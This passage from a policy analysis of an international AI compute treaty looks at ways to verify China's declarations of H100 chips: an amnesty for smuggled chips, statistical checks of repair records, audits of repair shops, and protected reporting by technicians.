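Another rule in the draft treaty would delay repairs. Countries must give at least 14 days' notice before anyone moves a chip, and the international body must approve the move. The rule has an exception for safety and security emergencies, but a broken module would rarely qualify. Two weeks of downtime can cost an owner more than the repair, so many would be tempted to send the module without telling anyone. An agreement could avoid this by letting owners send it immediately and report the move within a day.

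### An amnesty for smuggled chips

An owner who declares a smuggled H100 supplies evidence that someone broke US law, though China doesn't regard holding the chip as an offence. A company that does all its business in China has little to fear from an American fine, while one with foreign customers or suppliers could lose a lot.

Under an amnesty, Chinese owners would declare their chips by a deadline, and the US government would promise not to use the declarations to punish them. Owners would report each chip's serial number and location but would not have to report how it arrived. Beijing could then submit the list without calling its own companies smugglers, and Washington wouldn't have to say that the exports had been legal.

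Washington could also let Nvidia service declared chips, which would require an exception to General Prohibition Ten. Owners would get official parts and repairs, and Nvidia would learn when the chips broke. Scher and Thiergart suggest similar incentives for lawful owners, such as tax breaks or infrastructure support for universities and startups that move small numbers of chips into large data centers.

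The main objection to an amnesty is that it rewards smuggling. It could also encourage more smuggling, because buyers who expected an amnesty would hurry to bring in chips before it began. The governments could limit it to chips in China before a certain date, but owners would have to prove when theirs arrived. A dated repair record is one of the few documents that might help. Congress, which has been considering tighter chip controls, might refuse an amnesty on any terms.

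According to the draft treaty, voluntary declarations would probably not be enough, because some owners are likely to refuse and each government is likely to suspect the other of hiding chips. This is a good reason not to rely on an amnesty alone. Owners would have more reason to use it if inspections and penalties followed the deadline. Even then, a military laboratory that wanted to keep its chips secret would gain little from an American promise not to prosecute.

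### Checking repair records against the declaration

Repair records could test a declaration without showing foreign inspectors the names of a shop's customers. Suppose China declares 200,000 H100s. An auditor whom both governments accept then gets the serial numbers of 5,000 different H100s that shops repaired during the year. If 3,500 are on the declared list and 1,500 are not, and both groups are equally likely to visit a shop, then:

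undeclared H100s = 200,000 × 1,500 / 3,500 ≈ 86,000

As with the ratio of H100 to H800 repairs, the unknown failure rate cancels out.

The result would be too low if people who hid their chips also avoided outside repair shops, and too high if declared chips went to Nvidia for repair instead, as they might after an amnesty. Donor boards would also cause errors unless the auditor could compare processor identities. Older records may not include these identities, and a small firm may have kept few records at all.

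Shops would also have reason to leave jobs off their lists, since customers who value secrecy would leave a firm that reported them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes surprise audits of companies that make and distribute chips, including checks against shipping papers and purchase data. Auditors could do the same at repair shops, comparing the number of recorded jobs with the parts each shop had bought. They would need China's permission to enter, and China could refuse access to any shop that worked for the military.

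### Interviews and protected reporting

Technicians may know about chips that appear in no record. Those who work inside a large data center would know about fleets repaired only in-house, which the other measures would mostly miss.

A declaration system could extend whistleblower programs and interviews to people who repair chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends secure and sometimes anonymous channels for people who report secret AI projects, with strong incentives if possible. It notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention explicitly gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility. The draft treaty would protect people who report hidden chips and suggests that governments interview technicians who know how to build data centers. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to work well.

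A technician could provide a useful tip without knowing much. For example, if a technician reports that a shop returns 50 repaired H100s a month to the same address, a 9 percent annual failure rate implies a fleet of about 6,700 chips, or more if some failed chips go elsewhere. According to the draft treaty, intelligence services could probably find sites with around 10,000 H100s by other means, but it is uncertain whether they could find sites with 1,000, and those with fewer than 100 would likely be difficult to find. Tips from repair shops would be most valuable for these smaller sites.

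The technician would take a serious risk. Reuters' sources asked for anonymity even to describe a business that is legal in China. Someone who told a foreign inspector about a military data center could be prosecuted for revealing state secrets, and the government promising protection would have the most reason to punish the disclosure. Anonymous reporting would reduce the danger but make false tips harder to check, especially if there were a reward. Many repairers also receive modules by courier and may know only a dealer's address, so inspectors would often have to trace the chip through that dealer to find the data center.
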